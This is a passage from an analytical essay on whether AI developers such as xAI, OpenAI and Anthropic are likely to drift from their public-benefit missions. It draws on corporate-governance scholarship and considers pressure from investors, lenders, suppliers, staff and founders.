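Musk founded xAI in March 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation. The public benefit in its incorporation papers was the general one found in benefit corporation laws, a positive effect on society and the environment as a whole. That summer, he presented the company as an effort to understand the universe and as an alternative to OpenAI, which he thought had abandoned its principles.

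xAI's legal status as a benefit corporation was its only mission lock. It had no foundation or trust, and Musk controlled the company. Nevada records show that xAI had ended its benefit status by May 9, 2024, about 14 months after adopting it. xAI did not announce the change, and few people knew about it until CNBC reported it in August 2025, citing the state's records.

Later that May, xAI announced that it had raised $6 billion from investors. The investors may have preferred an ordinary company, but no public document shows that they asked for one, and investors have put large sums into Anthropic and other PBCs without making them give up that status. Musk's lawyers may also have thought that benefit status invited lawsuits and had no commercial value.

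Critics also noticed the timing because Musk had first sued OpenAI in February 2024, accusing it of putting profit ahead of humanity. Within about ten weeks, his own company, xAI, had dropped its legal commitment to the public. xAI has not explained the decision. The best defense is that the commitment had little legal force and the company's scientific aim stayed the same, though this would also mean that the original status was a weak promise.

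It is hard to tell whether xAI's conduct drifted, because it had released its first chatbot, Grok, only six months before it stopped being a benefit corporation. Its later record would have been awkward for a company with that status. It ran gas turbines without permits to power a data center in Memphis, where residents already complained of polluted air, and said the turbines were temporary and exempt. In early 2026, regulators in several countries investigated Grok after users used it to produce sexualized images of real people, and xAI then restricted the feature. Neither case shows that the old status, which only shareholders could have enforced, would have made a difference.

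xAI merged with Musk's social network X in March 2025, and his rocket company SpaceX bought the combined business in February 2026. SpaceX sold shares to the public that June under terms that, as Ya Libnan notes, concentrated power with Musk. Its shareholders bought into an ordinary company, with no public benefit in its charter for a later board to keep or abandon.

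## How far does this record apply to AI developers?

The older cases are a better guide to how AI developers might drift than to how likely they are to do it. Most of the pressure in those cases came from shareholders, a buyer or a dominant customer. OpenAI and Anthropic have stronger defenses against outside shareholders than most benefit corporations do, but they depend heavily on their staff, their suppliers and a few leaders, and legal forms do little about that dependence. xAI no longer has a mission lock to test.

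### The case that they will drift

In 2017 the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described how companies can abandon social aims that their own shareholders support, a process they called amoral drift. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a buyer who plans to pollute a river offers a shareholder $1,000 more than her shares are worth. She would give up $5,000 to keep the river clean if the choice were hers alone. But her shares have only one chance in 10,000 of deciding the outcome, so the river counts for 50 cents in her decision, and she sells. The other shareholders reason the same way, and the buyer takes over the company. Directors who foresee this may have the company start polluting before anyone bids, so that a bidder would have nothing to gain.

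Remedies for mission drift such as extra votes for the founder or a board like a charitable foundation's take power away from ordinary shareholders. OpenAI and Anthropic adopted similar measures. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that they guarded against the wrong people. AI developers pay scarce researchers and some suppliers partly in shares, because startups have little else to offer. These people, whom the chapter calls superstakeholders, want profit as much as any investor does, and they can also cripple the company by leaving.

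The chapter's main evidence is the OpenAI board's failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman. Microsoft promised jobs to all of OpenAI's employees and helped to negotiate his return. Altman had told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off OpenAI's access to its servers. The explanation fits the facts, though the chapter describes it as partly speculation. Many employees may have thought the board was wrong, and it's hard to separate that belief from their financial interest because both gave them reason to support Altman.

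The problem has probably grown since then. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026) reports that OpenAI's old structure capped the returns of employees as well as investors. The 2025 recapitalization removed those caps.

Fisch and Solomon (2021), in *The “Value” of a Public Benefit Corporation*, argue that a vague purpose can shift with the preferences of whoever runs or owns the company, which is another reason to expect drift. They read the charters of 14 PBCs (the four then listed and the ten largest with venture capital) and found most of the stated purposes too vague to enforce. The insurer Lemonade, for instance, aims to be "the world's most loved insurance company". Only MPower's purpose, lending to students from low-income backgrounds, seemed measurable.

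Anthropic's purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit is at least as vague as Lemonade's. But Fisch and Solomon also assumed that ordinary shareholders would elect the board, and this part of their argument applies much less to Anthropic and hardly at all to OpenAI.

### The case that they may not

Defenders of the PBC say that the duty to balance can change how directors think. *A Strong First Step* (2026) argues that boards taking the duty seriously will consider all the costs and benefits of a decision, not just its effect on profit. That is plausible, but a board that takes the duty seriously is already fairly unlikely to drift from its mission.

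Anthropic's trust is supposed to supply such directors. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley and colleagues (2023), who helped design the trust, described shareholders' power to amend it by supermajority as a failsafe against the trustees. The required supermajority was to grow as Anthropic's technology became more powerful. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a forum post written before the company published its prospectus, cited the same power as a reason to doubt that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

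The rules on suing the trustees have a similar weakness. According to the Harvard chapter, the company and large, long-standing shareholders can enforce the trust agreement. They might sue trustees who cost Anthropic money but would have little reason to sue trustees who let it release a profitable but dangerous model.

*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) argues that trustees and foundation directors may also go too far in protecting a mission. The Ben & Jerry's boycott left the Israeli licensee able to sell the ice cream permanently, and after OpenAI's board failed to remove Altman, some of the company's most safety-minded researchers left to start competitors. Fried and Reiter conclude that people who guard a mission are most dangerous when investors cannot remove them, so in May 2026 they preferred Anthropic's structure, which let a supermajority of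 shareholders end the trust.

Fried and Reiter are right that enforcing a mission can backfire. But their evidence is only two failures, and both also fit the opposite explanation, that the guardians had too little power. If Unilever had been unable to sell the Israeli business, the boycott would have continued. It's also unclear whether OpenAI became less safe. And since Anthropic's listing, the power to end the trust has rested mainly with its founders, so Fried and Reiter's expectation that investors will restrain the trustees may no longer hold.

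Research on foundation-owned companies gives defenders some support. In the Harvard chapter's interpretation, these companies do well when the foundation's directors are separate from management but still think of themselves as owners. Anthropic's trustees are separate from management, but they may not feel much like owners because they serve one-year terms and have no financial stake. OpenAI has the opposite problem because nearly all of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

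Roberto Tallarita, who first applied the idea of amoral drift to AI companies, argued in 2023 that good governance could help for a while but that governments would have to take over. He compared the controls needed for catastrophic risks to those on nuclear proliferation. In November 2026 he discussed Anthropic's prospectus with Frazier (2026) in *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*. Their discussion included what could make a safety commitment last when it conflicts sharply with profit. The older cases suggest four situations in which that could happen.

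### A rescue by lenders

MPower's lenders gained control because MPower was about to run out of cash. Anthropic is far from that point. It had $131 billion on hand before its listing, by Mowshowitz's count. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the share sales brought in about $117 billion more after costs.

But its future bills are larger still, including $417 billion in leases for computing and infrastructure (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*). If revenue fell short, Anthropic might have to borrow on terms set by lenders. Its supplier Broadcom already offers $42 billion in financing at 9%, with the interest added to the debt instead of paid in cash (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). If Anthropic borrowed the whole sum at once and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about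 $65 billion.

Anthropic's board would decide whether to accept a rescue. Lenders could not outvote the founders by converting debt into shares, because new shares do not dilute the founders' special share. But lenders could ask the founders to give up that share, or demand a loan agreement that gives them a veto over management. The trust's directors could object, but the other directors could outvote them. A shareholder with a large enough stake could sue, but would have little chance of winning after the MPower ruling. Nobody knows how much the founders would concede to avoid bankruptcy.

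OpenAI's lenders would probably need the foundation's agreement, because it appoints the company's directors and, according to Fried and Reiter, can veto major transactions. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could object if the terms broke the 2025 settlement. But the foundation holds most of its wealth in OpenAI shares, so the foundation's directors might accept harsh terms to save the company. Outsiders know less about OpenAI's debts because it is still private.

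### A very high bid

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that Elon Musk offered so much for Twitter in 2022 that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, whatever they thought of him as an owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation may accept or refuse such an offer, so the outcome depends on who they are and who can replace them.

In February 2025 a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI, and Altman rejected it. This was an easy test, because the foundation's stake alone was worth about $130 billion eight months later. A harder test would be an offer far above any price the foundation expected to get by waiting. The foundation's directors would decide, and the attorneys general could object. Like the Hershey trustees, the directors would have to judge whether a charity can do more good with the money or with control of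 the business. They could reasonably choose the money if they thought rivals would soon overtake OpenAI anyway.

Nobody can buy Anthropic against its founders' wishes, and there are other good reasons to think a sale unlikely. Few companies could afford Anthropic, competition authorities would probably object to a purchase by one that could, and the founders have promised to give away most of their wealth. But if the founders did want to sell, the trust's three directors could not stop them by themselves.

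### Dependence on a supplier

AI developers depend on large technology companies for computing power and money, much as Mozilla depends on Google for revenue. Google helps fund Anthropic and also builds competing models, so it is both a partner and a rival, as it is to Mozilla.

The suppliers have little formal power at Anthropic. The prospectus describes a class of shares with no ordinary vote, held mainly by business partners, and Rijo reports that Amazon can own no more than 12% of the company. But Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. A developer that delays a model for safety reasons could therefore miss a target and lose funding, even though Google has no say in the decision. Zinner reports that Anthropic could still request $10 billion from Google after the listing, a small sum compared with its cash. Broadcom bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock and is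 now a supplier, a shareholder and a possible lender.

Anthropic is better protected than Mozilla because it has several suppliers, while Mozilla relies on one customer. If one supplier made an unacceptable demand, Anthropic could try to move its work elsewhere, though probably not quickly. But all of them profit when Anthropic buys more computing power and sells more AI, so having several does not remove the pressure to grow.

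Management negotiates these contracts, and Anthropic's trustees can object only by choosing different directors. OpenAI's foundation can replace the whole board, but that power did not help it resist Microsoft in 2023. Competition authorities offer another check, though they protect competition rather than a company's mission. Microsoft gave up its observer's seat on OpenAI's board because of antitrust concerns, and in 2024 Britain's regulator investigated Google's investment in Anthropic. It remains unknown whether a supplier would threaten to withhold computing power over a safety decision, and whether a board would resist.

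### The founders leave

Companies often lose their mission's strongest defender when a founder leaves. At Anthropic, founders leaving could instead strengthen the trust, because their special share lapses if too few of them remain. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company once the share lapses.

Until then, power would become more concentrated as founders left. If four of the seven left, the other three would still control a majority of the vote, and any two of them could apparently decide how to cast it. The trust could object through its directors but could not replace the remaining founders. Once the share lapsed, the founders would lose that majority, and ordinary shareholders would elect three directors. The trustees would then face more direct pressure from the stock market, and nobody knows whether they would use their power more determinedly than the Hershey trustees used theirs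 to expand the school.

Most of OpenAI's founders have already left. The company's board would choose Altman's successor, and the foundation could replace the board if it disagreed with the choice. Staff could object, as they did in 2023, when they demanded the return of Altman, a popular leader. They might accept a new chief executive more readily if Altman left by choice, but it is unclear whether the board could now remove him against his will.

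### What is different about AI

AI developers' need for capital makes drift more likely. Of the differences between them and the organizations in this record, this one has the best support. OpenAI changed its structure twice to raise money, and investors' demands helped cause the second change. The need may ease if the companies earn enough to fund themselves. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic took in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026, but he also thinks it will need more computing power than it has committed to buy, so its need for capital may not ease for years.

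Drift is harder to detect when a mission has no agreed measure. Researchers could at least count microfinance loans and hospital deaths, but "benefit to humanity" might mean cheaper medicine, fewer dangerous releases or more people using AI. Sarah Kreps of Cornell told Ortutay that people in Silicon Valley may sincerely believe whatever they are doing is good for humanity. There is good evidence that the purposes are vague, but much less that companies with vague purposes drift more. Fisch and Solomon did not compare how companies with vague and specific purposes later behaved.

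The lack of a measure also makes it hard to pay people for keeping to the mission. The Harvard chapter considers giving employees extra shares when the company meets safety goals. Such awards usually cover about three years, but a mistake made today might cause harm much later. The board that judged whether the company had met its goals might also have drifted from the mission. Another proposal is cheap debt that converts into shares, diluting the existing owners, if the company abandons its mission. That could work for a small company, but few lenders would accept low returns on the sums AI developers need.

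Competition has a less certain effect. It restrained converted health insurers because customers could leave if premiums rose. Customers can also leave an AI developer whose models are unreliable, but they may leave a cautious one if a rival releases a better model first. Anthropic gave this as a reason for dropping its promise to pause even if rivals did not, which suggests that competition makes such promises harder to keep. Most of the evidence for this comes from the developers' own explanations, which also justify doing what is profitable.

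Drift is probably more likely when the harm falls on outsiders rather than customers, though the support for this is mainly theoretical. In the worked example of Glaeser and Shleifer's model, the entrepreneur gained 10 as a nonprofit and 8 as a for-profit, because buyers paid more for better quality. If the extra quality protects only strangers, so that buyers pay 40 either way, the entrepreneur still gains 8 as a for-profit but only 2 as a nonprofit. Similarly, a company buying an AI model may pay for accurate answers, but it has little reason to pay for a lower risk of catastrophe that everyone shares. Hospitals that cut unprofitable emergency care after converting offer a partial parallel, since the people harmed were not the best-paying customers.

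Staff can push a company toward its mission or away from it. At OpenAI in 2023 they helped to defeat a board that said it was protecting the mission, while Anthropic exists because some of OpenAI's staff left partly over safety. Very valuable shares probably make staff more likely to oppose such a board than to leave over safety. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust, which would give its staff formal as well as informal power. A single revolt at OpenAI is weak evidence of how Anthropic's staff would use that power.

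Public scrutiny should make drift less likely. Gadinis expects Anthropic to reveal more now that it is listed, partly to win investors' trust. Scrutiny has already helped produce the settlement with two attorneys general that kept OpenAI's nonprofit in control. But such settlements can change, and one commentator told Fortune that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify this one because its structure made a share offering difficult. Scrutiny also depends on someone noticing, and more than a year passed before the press reported that xAI had given up its benefit status.
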